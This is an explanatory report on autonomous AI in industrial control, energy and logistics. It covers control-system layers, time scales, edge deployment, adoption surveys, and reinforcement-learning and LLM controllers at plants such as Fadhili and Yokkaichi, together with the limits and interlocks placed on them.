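# Autonomous AI in industrial operations, energy and logistics: where it makes real-time decisions, and what limits it needs

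## What agentic edge AI is and where it sits in an industrial control system

Agentic edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the equipment it manages and pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself. It may change a furnace's temperature in a factory, a battery's output on a power grid, or a truck's route in a mine. These uses all fall within operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the office systems that handle orders and email.

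Automatic control is much older than AI. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) traces the speed control of today's power stations back to the governors that James Watt adopted for steam engines in the eighteenth century. More recently, software that learned its behaviour, instead of following rules an engineer wrote, has begun to make choices that people at control desks used to make.

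### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose steam heats an industrial dryer to 150 °C. A sensor sends the temperature to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer close to the machine. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value in its memory, and calculates how far to open the steam valve. A motor moves the valve, the temperature follows, and the sensor sends its next reading. This circuit of sensor, controller and actuator is a control loop, the basic unit of OT in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the handbook of the US standards institute. Many controllers use a formula with three terms, abbreviated PID:

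valve opening = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Here e is the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants when setting up the plant, and the formula does not adjust them from data. This fast, conventional layer is called regulatory control.

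When the product comes out slightly damp, the operator raises the setpoint to 152 °C on a control-room screen. The new setpoint goes to the PLC, the error e becomes two degrees, and the loop opens the valve. Choosing the setpoint is supervisory control, the slower layer. On a single site, the screen usually belongs to a distributed control system (DCS), which oversees many local controllers. For pipelines, railways and power networks, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does the same job over long distances. A SCADA centre polls its field devices at regular intervals, for which NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples, and can send them new setpoints.

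If the valve sticks open, a separate safety instrumented system takes over. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a hard limit. According to NIST, it is often independent of the ordinary controls so that it keeps working if they fail, though some newer products let the two exchange data. Independence matters more when an AI system chooses the setpoints, because the safety system is the last defence against a bad choice.

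An AI agent can replace the operator in this chain without changing the rest of it. Joo and Kim (2026) describe such a case in *Narrow and Deep*, at a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. They asked an LLM agent, whose decisions come from a large language model that can call software tools, to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber. The agent runs on a server beside the equipment, which logs every measured point about every 15 seconds. On one night the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 per cent. A separate program, the action check, accepts or refuses each of the agent's commands. It accepted this one, wrote the new setpoint to the plant and read it back. The PLC then acted on the setpoint as it would have if a person had entered it. Later, when the dew point was near the top of the target band, the agent lowered the setpoint to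 5.5 per cent.

### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly draw these layers as a stack called the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies and published in December 2025, gives examples of AI at each level.

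| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
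| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflows, joint analysis of OT and office data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant's OT network. Very few of the examples in the table act on equipment. Every example at levels 2 and 3 produces a forecast, an alert or a recommendation, and a model comes close to controlling equipment only at level 1.

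The Korean agent does not fit the agencies' description, because it is a language model and it wrote a setpoint, which is a level 2 job. The agencies were describing typical practice in late 2025 and did not prohibit other uses, though they did advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. Ten months later, researchers were publishing results from systems that went beyond that practice.

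Some machines fit the model badly for another reason. A driverless truck carries its sensors, controllers and supervisory system in one chassis, whereas a refinery spreads these levels over several networks.

### Time scales

The layers also differ in speed. Protection works in milliseconds. For example, a relay guarding a power line must trip its breaker within tens of milliseconds of a fault. Regulation takes seconds, supervision minutes, and scheduling hours. These times are orders of magnitude and vary by plant. NIST cautions that "real time" has no fixed unit and that the requirement must be stated for each application, so a supplier's promise of real-time AI means little unless the supplier specifies a response time.

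The power grid goes through the whole sequence when a large generator fails. The stored energy of the remaining spinning machines immediately slows the fall in frequency, as Dall'Anese and colleagues explain. Governors stop the fall over the next few seconds. Over tens of seconds to minutes, a slower controller adjusts the generators' setpoints to return the frequency to normal. Dispatch then revises the schedule, taking cost into account. *Smart energy management* (2024), a design study for a combined energy system, uses similar steps. It pairs a fast controller that acts every 5 seconds with a slow one that acts every minute, under a scheduler that plans the next 24 hours in one-hour blocks.

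These speeds are clearly separated because fast and slow controllers otherwise interfere with each other (*A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures*, 2024). In the Korean test chamber, Joo and Kim report that the temperature responds to a change in the supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours. If the response is a simple exponential, only 1 − e^(−10/180), or about 5 per cent, of the final effect is visible after ten minutes. A human or software supervisor that checks then will see almost nothing and may raise the setpoint again, which can make the temperature overshoot hours later. The plant's action check therefore enforces a waiting time between automated changes.

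Engineers may narrow the gaps between these time scales. Batteries and solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, programmable electronics that respond much faster than turbines, and Dall'Anese and colleagues discuss control designs that compress the old time scales. They add that a controller can use the extra speed safely only if its design accounts for the physics and limits that matter at that speed.

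Language models are slow by these standards. In a chemical-plant simulation in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), the model's action takes effect about three minutes after the alarm that triggers the model. That delay is too long for protection and most regulation, but it does no harm in much of supervision.

### Why run AI at the edge

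NIST defines edge computing as computing spread along the path between the source of the data and the cloud. The term covers both a chip inside a motor drive and a server room at the back of the plant. Operators put AI there to reduce delay, to keep it running when the connection is lost, and to keep data confidential.

Delay is the best-known reason to run an agent at the edge, but it applies to the fewest decisions. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, put the round trip to a cloud-hosted agent at 100 to 500 milliseconds. That is too slow for the vehicle control loops that Huq and Reyes describe in *Agentic Edge AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, which close in under 100 milliseconds and run entirely on board. The Korean dew point took 15 to 21 minutes to enter its target band after the first command, so a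 half-second round trip would have added less than a thousandth to that time.

For slow decisions, the case for running AI on site rests on the other two reasons, connectivity and confidentiality. If the connection drops for an hour, a cloud-hosted supervisor receives no plant data for that hour, so the site needs either a local agent or a local fallback, which is the conventional control, manual operation or safe stop that takes over when the AI is unavailable. Confidentiality matters at least as much in practice. Pressures, flows and temperatures can reveal how a company makes its product, and CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on such readings may retain them far longer than the plant would have. Joo and Kim note that plant data often stay within the operator's own network, and that developers are therefore building agents on open-weight models, which anyone can download and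 run on site.

Many tasks don't need an edge computer for speed. Training models, comparing machines across a fleet, forecasting maintenance and planning the next day's schedule can all tolerate a network delay, and most benefit from the larger computers in a data centre.

Hardware also limits where language models can run. According to Rüb and Gerhards, industrial gateways with gigabytes of memory can now run small language models, while microcontrollers, the chips inside individual devices, typically have less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. Even a model with 1.1 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 550 megabytes, roughly a thousand times that amount. AI on a microcontroller is therefore a tiny network that classifies vibrations or detects anomalies.

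"Edge" may also describe only part of a system. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on a small computer beside a sorting line, but the language model the agents used ran in a remote computing centre. A buyer who wants protection from lost connections has to ask where both the agent and the model run.

### Three technologies under one label

A reinforcement-learning controller is trained by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose a suitable action for each state of the equipment. Its designers define a reward, for instance one that subtracts the energy bill and a penalty for every minute outside the permitted temperature range. Training then adjusts the controller to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. The trained controller converts sensor readings into a number, such as a setpoint, often within milliseconds and on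 modest hardware. It does not process text, such as manuals or written instructions. Its main weakness is that training covers only the states the simulator produced.

LLM agents can take in text such as a goal, an alarm list and an operating procedure, and they respond by calling a tool. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) divides their work in a process plant into two patterns. In one, the agent chooses among discrete options, such as which route material should take around a failed unit. In the other, it adjusts a few supervisory setpoints and leaves the low-level loops alone, for example by cutting throughput instead of demanding more cooling. Alhazmi builds that restriction into the software. The model can propose a setpoint, a prepared procedure or a shutdown, but the interface has no command that moves an actuator directly. Unlike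 every other controller in the plant, these agents can respond to the same readings with different actions on different days because, as CISA and its partners point out, developers usually build randomness into a language model's output.

Vehicles and robots use perception and planning systems. Neural networks turn camera, radar and laser readings into objects and distances, a planner picks a path, and conventional controllers steer and brake. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such machines embodied agents, as distinct from software-only agents, and holds them to stricter demands on timing, accuracy and safety because their actions directly affect physical equipment. Checking setpoints does not prevent perception failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

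Some factory AI falls outside this category because it finishes its work before the machine starts. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested wrote the control program for the sorting line and installed it on a small computer. The program's fixed logic then coordinated the conveyor and the robot, without a language model controlling each movement.

Definitions of agentic AI differ over which of these count. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written for organisations of every kind, describes agents that rely on an AI model "such as an LLM" to reason, decide and act. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines agentic AI more by what a system does than by the content it produces. Huq and Reyes give the narrowest definition. In their account, every agentic edge device contains an orchestrator,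 probably a small language model, that receives a broad goal from the user, breaks it into tasks and assigns these to specialised agents, all on the device. The device may use the cloud but must be able to work without it.

That definition suits one of their main examples, a household robot from Samsung. It would exclude a reinforcement-learning controller that runs a cooling plant continuously, since nothing in it breaks a goal into tasks. It also fits poorly with their own list of devices, which includes robotaxis and delivery robots, many of which have driven for years without a language model. For questions of safety, the broad reading is better because a steam valve opens just as far whichever kind of software chose the setpoint.

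### A ladder of authority

How much a system is allowed to do is separate from how capable it is. Ren and colleagues rank industrial agents on five levels of capability, from assistance with tools up to self-evolution. A plant could limit a high-ranking agent to writing suggestions, while the PID loop on the steam valve, which has no intelligence, acts thousands of times a day without human approval.

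*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, does grade authority. Its four categories run from a person deciding, through a person reviewing, to autonomous action in low-risk and then in high-risk matters. It places four papers in the third category, all in comfort or advisory settings, and none in the fourth. The scale is useful but mixes who decides with how much is at stake. Five steps keep the first question apart from the second:

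1. **Advice.** The AI recommends, and a person decides and acts. This is advisory mode.
2. **Action after approval.** The AI prepares the command and carries it out once a person agrees. The person is in the loop.
3. **Action within a fixed band.** The AI acts alone inside limits that people set beforehand, and anything outside them needs a person or meets a refusal.
4. **Action with a person watching.** The AI acts across its whole task, while a person follows events and can intervene. The person is on the loop.
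5. **Action with no one watching.** People learn of the decision afterwards, from a log or from its effects.

From the third step upward, the AI runs in closed-loop mode, where its decisions take effect without anyone's approval. Control engineers use "closed loop" in an older sense, for any controller that corrects itself by feedback. The steam valve's loop is closed in that sense no matter who or what picks the setpoint. Sales material does not always make clear which sense applies.

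The Korean agent was on the third step because it could move the humidity setpoint between 3 and 7 per cent without approval. One installation can also be on several steps at once. For example, it might set fan speed on its own but only give advice on anything that involves a boiler.

The fourth step depends heavily on the time scale. Someone watching a dew point drift over 15 minutes can read the trend, ask a colleague and reverse the change. When a truck's control loop closes in under 100 milliseconds, a person watching can stop the truck but cannot veto its decision whether to brake.

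## What surveys say about adoption by sector

The main surveys of AI in business mostly ask whether a company uses AI, or agents, so they reveal little about how much authority companies have given it. The published share answering yes ranges from one company in ten to almost nine in ten, depending on who answered and what counted as use.

### The ZEDEDA surveys

The most specific figure on agentic edge AI comes from ZEDEDA, a Californian company that sells software for managing edge computers. In February 2026 the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 600 IT and operations managers in the US and Germany on its behalf. According to ZEDEDA's *Enterprise Edge AI Reaches Inflection Point* (2026), 86 per cent of enterprises with active edge AI were pursuing agentic capabilities. Most of these were only researching the idea. They made up 50 per cent of all enterprises with active edge AI, while 21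 per cent were running pilots and 15 per cent had autonomous agents in production "with minimal human intervention".

The percentages also exclude companies without edge AI, which make up 12 per cent of the sample in ZEDEDA's *Edge AI Moves into Mainstream* (2026), a summary of the same survey. Across all 600 respondents, the 86 per cent falls to 76 per cent and the 15 per cent to 13 per cent, or about 79 managers. (ZEDEDA sometimes applies the original percentages to "respondents" in general, in which case the 15 per cent would be 90 managers.) At least 38 per cent of the sample counted as "active" even though they had not gone beyond an experiment or a pilot with any kind of edge AI.

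ZEDEDA breaks some of the 2026 results down by country and company size, but not by sector. The most common uses of edge AI in production were customer experience and computer vision, at 45 per cent each, followed by monitoring (41), energy optimisation (40) and predictive maintenance (38). Those figures cover all edge AI, with or without agents, so they don't show whether the agents in the 15 per cent are controlling boilers, for example, or choosing adverts for shop screens.

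ZEDEDA did publish sector figures a year earlier, in *97% of CIOs Have Edge AI on Their Roadmap*. Of 301 chief information officers in the US, 30 per cent said they had fully deployed AI at the edge, rising to 40 per cent in manufacturing and 50 per cent in retail. These figures cover edge AI in general, so they would include a camera that only alerts a worker to scratched parts. The sector groups must also have been fairly small. If 50 of the 301 worked in manufacturing, sampling error alone would be about 14 percentage points either way.

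The two surveys are hard to compare because the second used different questions and a different mix of managers, and covered two countries instead of one. ZEDEDA nevertheless reads them as a trend. Computer Weekly's *C-suite execs flag core nature of edge AI to business strategy* reports that 45 per cent of the businesses surveyed have edge AI in production, but in ZEDEDA's release, 45 per cent is the figure for each of the two most common uses.

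### Official statistics

National statistical offices survey businesses of all sizes and have no commercial interest in edge software. In the US, 19.8 per cent of firms reported using AI in the survey period ending 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and around 14 per cent in retail.

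The wording of the question also affects these numbers. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions", as quoted in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, compared the two versions. Under the old question, 10 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2025, and under the new one 17.3 per cent did in November. Most of that increase must come from the change in wording, since the old measure had taken more than a year and a half to rise from 4.6 to 10 per cent. The old question was better for measuring AI in industrial control, because a factory that only uses a chatbot to write its brochures can answer yes to the new one.

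*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Census Bureau researchers, found that 52 per cent of the firms using AI had it in sales and marketing and 41 per cent in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were the functions least likely to have it, and manufacturing trailed the knowledge-based sectors. About 117,000 businesses answered, far more than in any supplier's survey, but they were only one in ten of those the Bureau approached. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it rises from 18 to 32 per cent in the working paper version when firms are weighted by number of employees. Refineries, ports and power companies tend to be large, so a simple count of firms probably understates how far AI has reached them.

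In the European Union, 20.0 per cent of companies used at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The share was 34 per cent in electricity and other utilities, and generally below 12 per cent in transport and storage. The utilities figure does not show how many companies use AI on the power grid, because a utility that uses AI to sort customers' letters counts the same as one that uses it to dispatch batteries. Across all EU companies, the most common application was text mining.

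AI adoption in British transport and storage was 27.1 per cent, up 11 percentage points since the previous December, according to figures that the parcel company Parcelhero passed on to IT Brief UK. This figure includes AI used in any part of the business, including a haulier's office.

| Sector | US, any business function | EU, at least one AI technology | UK, any part of the business | ZEDEDA 2025, edge AI fully deployed |
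|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 19.8% | 20.0% | – | 30% |
| Manufacturing | Lower half of sectors | – | 27.1% | 40% |
| Electricity and utilities | – | 34% | – | – |
| Transport and storage | Among the laggards | Generally below 12% | 27.1% | – |
| Retail | About 14% | – | 32.3% | 50% |
| Information | 39.7% | Over 60% | – | – |

Retail has the oddest results, leading ZEDEDA's 2025 survey but falling below the national average in the Census figures, even though ZEDEDA's measure, full deployment at the edge, is much stricter than the Census measure, any use of AI in the past two weeks. This is most likely because ZEDEDA surveyed chief information officers, whom most shops do not have, so its sample covers the chains and misses nearly all other retailers. Other suppliers openly restrict their samples. For its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), the network equipment maker Cisco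 surveyed more than 350 manufacturing managers, all at firms with annual revenues above $100 million.

The 2026 figure for agents has the same problem. If 13 per cent of all firms had autonomous agents at the edge in February, that share would exceed the 10 per cent of US firms that had used AI of any kind to produce goods or services five months earlier. Growth could explain some of the gap, but it is more likely that ZEDEDA's respondents were unusually keen on AI or defined "agent" broadly.

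German surveys also differ widely. *Industrie 4.0* (2025), from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, found that 42 per cent of industrial companies were using AI in production in March 2025. Bitkom's examples were monitoring machines, controlling robots and vehicles, and saving energy. Yet its *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) reported that only 17 per cent of companies with 20 or more employees were using AI for any purpose at about that time, rising to 41 per cent a year later. Industry may have been ahead of the rest of the German economy, but differences in who took part in each survey probably explain part of the gap. Friedrich and Kagerl's *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (2026), based on a representative panel of about 15,000 workplaces, found that 24 per cent of German workplaces used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

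### Products at the Hannover fair

Another way to judge adoption is by what suppliers offer. Twelve analysts from the market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) noted 29 agent products for industry at the Hannover Messe trade fair. About 21 of them (72 per cent) were already on sale. The most common use was maintenance and troubleshooting. At the 2025 fair, the firm's analysts had found that most demonstrations of "agentic" AI were simple automation.

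The count is decent evidence that suppliers have moved on from prototypes, but poor evidence of use, because it is the same whether a product has thousands of customers or none. Exhibitors also bring products they hope to sell next. Even a sale is weak evidence that an agent has authority to act, since the buyer may keep it in advisory mode for years. Siemens charges €2,100 per user per year for its Eigen Engineering Agent, and the per-user price suggests a tool that an engineer uses directly.

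### Do agents act, or coordinate?

IoT Analytics concluded from the fair that agents had "crossed into autonomous execution" and now carry out multi-step industrial tasks with minimal human involvement. The trade publication TechTarget disagrees, saying industrial agents do "more coordination than control". They route work, check stock, suggest a technician and call in a person when something needs review. IDC (2026), another market research firm, is closer to TechTarget on timing. In April its analysts listed what still had to happen before agents at the edge would begin to scale, including safety standards that users and regulators accept.

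Much of this dispute is about the definition of execution. Both sides use the software company IFS as an example. IoT Analytics counts as execution an IFS agent that reads a technician's report, recognises a safety incident and files a separate incident record without asking anyone. TechTarget, writing about IFS's purchase of the agent developer TheLoops, classes updating a case or routing a work order as support and coordination. Both descriptions are fair, because the agent acts without approval but acts on a database.

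"Production" is as ambiguous as "agent". ZEDEDA uses it in the software developer's sense, for a system that is in live use and no longer a pilot. In the old Census question and Bitkom's survey, it referred to making things. A chatbot on a retailer's website is in production only in ZEDEDA's sense.

Some agents do control machinery. IoT Analytics also saw a Beckhoff system that turns an engineer's typed command into machine movements, and a demonstration based on a Colorado brewery, where a language model makes small changes through the SCADA system within limits that people set. TechTarget's claim, however, is about most organisations, so a few examples do not refute it. IoT Analytics adds that agents remain strongest in recommendations, handling exceptions and supervised execution. TechTarget's claim therefore describes present practice better, and the two firms differ mainly in how much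 weight they give to the early cases.

TechTarget's evidence is weaker than it looks. It cites a 2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption without naming it. The description closely matches *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The paper places each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use AI tools privately, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software on their own. In seven companies, the most advanced practice in regular use was an AI assistant (level 1). Four had agents for narrow tasks such as reviewing code (level 2), and one had several agents working together under human direction (level 3). Four of the 12 were experimenting with more advanced practices than those they used regularly.

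The interviews revealed four recurring barriers:

- **Context.** The information an agent needs is scattered over many systems, and there is often more of it than the model can take in at once.
- **Proprietary content.** Models do poorly on a company's own programming languages, hardware tools and internal terms, which hardly appear in their training data.
- **Non-determinism and qualification.** The same request can produce different outputs, and tests do not establish that an output does what its author intended.
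- **Confidentiality.** Data that must stay on site often require smaller local models, which participants found less capable.

But the study is about software development at these companies, and nobody in it describes an agent that runs a plant. The third barrier probably still applies. One company with safety obligations had built a set of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but could not use them for safety work because nobody could document the limits of their behaviour. An engineer who wants a language model to choose a furnace temperature would have to document the same thing. Other findings may not transfer, because it takes a skilled reader to decide whether generated code does what its author meant, while a program can instantly check whether a setpoint is within its limits. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, so the sample leans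 towards enthusiasts, which makes the low levels they found more striking.

None of these sources can rule out the opposite error, which is failing to count autonomous systems already in use. A manager whose cooling plant has run for years under a reinforcement-learning controller may think of it as automation and report no agents. Surveys that ask about "agents" could therefore miss some of the systems with the most authority over equipment while counting assistants that file reports.

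### What no survey has counted

A manager who tells Censuswide that the company has autonomous agents in production with minimal human intervention could mean an agent that files maintenance tickets, one that moves a setpoint within a narrow band, or one that runs a packing line unattended overnight. "Minimal" might mean one approval an hour or one a month. TechTarget suggests that buyers ask "What action can the agent take without approval?", but neither ZEDEDA nor the statistical offices have published an answer for any sector.

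These surveys also don't measure how often agents make decisions, because they all count companies. A firm with one agent in one warehouse counts the same toward ZEDEDA's 15 per cent as a firm with agents in forty plants. None of them included a question about how often operators overrode the agent or a safety system intervened.

ZEDEDA writes that enterprises "are seeing real returns from edge AI", but the figures it offers in support cover only how companies measure those returns. Half of respondents judge, or plan to judge, their projects by gains in efficiency, and 42 per cent by reductions in safety problems and other risks. Data on how much energy an agent saved, or how many batches it spoiled, has to come from the records of individual sites.

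## Process plants and factories where AI changes settings

The most detailed public accounts of AI changing settings in a process plant come from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and two of its customers. One customer is the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several reinforcement-learning controllers were "directly and autonomously" running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

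### The Fadhili gas plant

The controllers run the plant's acid gas removal unit. Natural gas often comes out of the ground mixed with hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and the unit washes these out with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind acid gases. Steam then heats it to drive the gases off so the plant can reuse the solution. The right amount of amine to circulate changes with the feed and the weather. Too much wastes steam and pumping power, and too little leaves acid gas in the product.

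Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and assessed their reliability. According to *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, the engineers tested how the controllers responded to a wide range of disturbances and how they behaved near the operating limits. The rollout then proceeded section by section, in three phases, until the AI controlled the unit's core process. The controllers work through the plant's existing distributed control system (DCS), and its interlocks remain in force. An interlock blocks an action, such as starting a pump while its outlet valve is shut, unless certain conditions hold. It should block commands from the AI just as it would those from an operator.

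Yokogawa reported that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, with a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was under way. Control Global's later article, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats the figures and describes the evaluation as still unfinished. An Aramco executive praised the project in the announcement but gave no figures.

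The announcement does not specify which valves or setpoints the controllers move, how often they act or how far they may go. It also does not explain how an operator takes back control, although the drop in manual interventions implies that operators still can. An engineer at another gas plant could copy the order of the rollout from it, but not the controllers' limits.

### How the controllers learn

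The Fadhili controllers use the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm, which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018.

The algorithm's foundation is dynamic policy programming, from *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the plant. After a few lucky trials, an ordinary learner may switch to a completely different policy. Dynamic policy programming discourages this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

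reward − (1/η) · KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. A small η makes the penalty heavy, so the policy changes little from one round to the next. Cui (2017), in the Nara dissertation *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, explains that this matters when trials are scarce because large jumps in policy make the learner's estimates unstable and can produce dangerous movements on a real machine.

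The learner keeps a preference Ψ(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and updates it in every round:

new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) + r(s, a) + γ · M(s′) − M(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. M is an average of the preferences in a state, weighted towards the best actions, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The preference for an action rises when the reward plus the discounted average for the next state exceeds the average for the current state. For example, if closing a steam valve slightly saves steam and keeps the process steady, the learner will come to prefer that move in similar conditions.

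A plant with dozens of sensors has too many states to list, which is the reason for the kernel technique. The learner keeps a set of reference samples from its trials and estimates the preference for any new situation from its similarity to them. Cui's version works as follows:

1. In the first round, the learner takes random actions and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. It adds a record to the reference set only if the existing samples approximate it poorly.
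3. It updates the preferences with the formula above and fits the weights of the reference samples to the result.
4. It runs new trials, choosing preferred actions more often while still trying others, and goes back to step 2.

With this method a robot hand learned to unscrew a bottle cap, a task with 32 state variables and 625 possible actions.

A chemical plant has many more combinations of actions. Ten valves that can each open, close or stay put allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The factorial technique scores each valve's moves separately, which leaves only 30 scores. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested a method closely related to FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant. The method performed about as well as a state-of-the-art controller built on a model of the process.

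The FKDPP algorithm does not use the plant's equations, and Engineer Live writes that it needs no predefined model, but the Fadhili project still needed a simulator, itself a model, for the controllers to practise on. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), expects a whole deployment to take one to two years, although the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials. Some of the remaining time goes into adjusting the algorithm's own parameters by trial and error. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a large part of the set-up work and proposes a method that tolerates poor parameter choices.

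None of these techniques guarantees safe operation. The KL penalty limits how much the policy changes between rounds of training, but it does not stop a trained controller from moving a valve sharply. Operating limits are built into the reward, which falls as the learner drifts out of bounds. This discourages the controller from crossing the limits but does not prevent it, although Gopalakrishnan describes them as boundaries that the controller cannot cross. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints "a major challenge" for reinforcement learning in process control.

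The theory guarantees only that, in the long run, approximation errors reduce the controller's reward by at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times their average size. With γ = 0.95, the value Cui used in simulations, that factor is 760, which is far too loose to reassure a plant manager. The firm limits at Fadhili therefore have to come from the interlocks and safety systems.

### Yokogawa's earlier trials

Yokogawa started with a water-tank experiment in 2019, in which its controller learned to hold the level in the lowest of three connected tanks while a device disturbed the flow at random. After the simulator study of 2020, Yokogawa approached the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic-rubber business is now ENEOS Materials. The two companies chose a distillation column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber.

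The column was hard to run because butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, and rain or snow could upset the process. Two valves had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. PID control had failed there, and so had advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to adjust PID setpoints. Operators adjusted the valves by hand instead, every 10 to 15 minutes as Gopalakrishnan remembers it.

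Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes AI that suggests setpoints to operators, AI that enters the setpoints itself, and AI that directly sets how far a valve opens. The Yokkaichi controller sets the valves directly, working below the supervisory layer with no PID loop in between.

The companies increased the controller's authority gradually. After training it in a simulator, they compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They then ran it on live data, and veteran operators judged its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the next stage, in which operators typed the AI's values into the DCS themselves. The controller then acted alone for 35 days in January and February 2022, with the interlocks and emergency shutdown still active and a plan for AI malfunctions in place.

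Some operators were nervous during those weeks because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it. Staff can switch the AI off at any time and return to normal DCS operation, but for these two valves that means manual control. The fallback therefore works only as long as operators can still control the valves by hand, which they now rarely do.

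ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable operation through winter and summer, with 40 per cent less steam used than under manual control. The controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the plant's staff would like to narrow that to about 2 per cent.

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same AI model remained usable after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but its later customer story says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers chose to improve it. A buyer should still ask how often the model needs revision, because each new version needs checking again.

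Yokogawa had begun selling FKDPP for its edge controllers a month before the formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023). Customers train a model through a separate learning service and run the result on a controller at the plant. The algorithm can also work in advisory mode. For Craft Bank, a brewer in Kyoto Prefecture, it produced a schedule of fermentation temperatures. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Control Global reports that fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

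### The 10 per cent rule at New Belgium

Gopalakrishnan told Control Global that plants can use generative AI for recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". At the 2026 Hannover fair, the computer maker Dell showed a system that would be an exception. It is for a centrifuge at New Belgium Brewing in Fort Collins, Colorado. PLC data feed a digital twin, a computer model that tracks the machine's state, and a language model looks for readings outside their limits. When it finds one, the system may change a parameter by up to 10 per cent through the SCADA system and then notify an operator, but larger changes require a person.

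IoT Analytics calls this a real-world example and "not a PoC" (proof of concept), but its report does not confirm that the language model has changed a setting on the working centrifuge. The Dell representative it quotes says only that "you may allow" the AI to make small changes, and offers the 10 per cent as an example. The analysts give no start date, number of changes or results, and they quote nobody from the brewery. The brewery is real, but for now it is safest to treat the system as a demonstration.

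The rule also needs a more exact definition before a plant could use it. Ten per cent of 4 °C is 0.4 °C, but 10 per cent of the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 39.2 °F, is 3.9 °F, or about 2.2 °C. Changing the units therefore makes the limit more than five times as wide. Several permitted steps in a row can also add up to a large change. A fixed range in physical units, like the 3 to 7 per cent humidity band at the Korean air-handling plant, avoids both problems.

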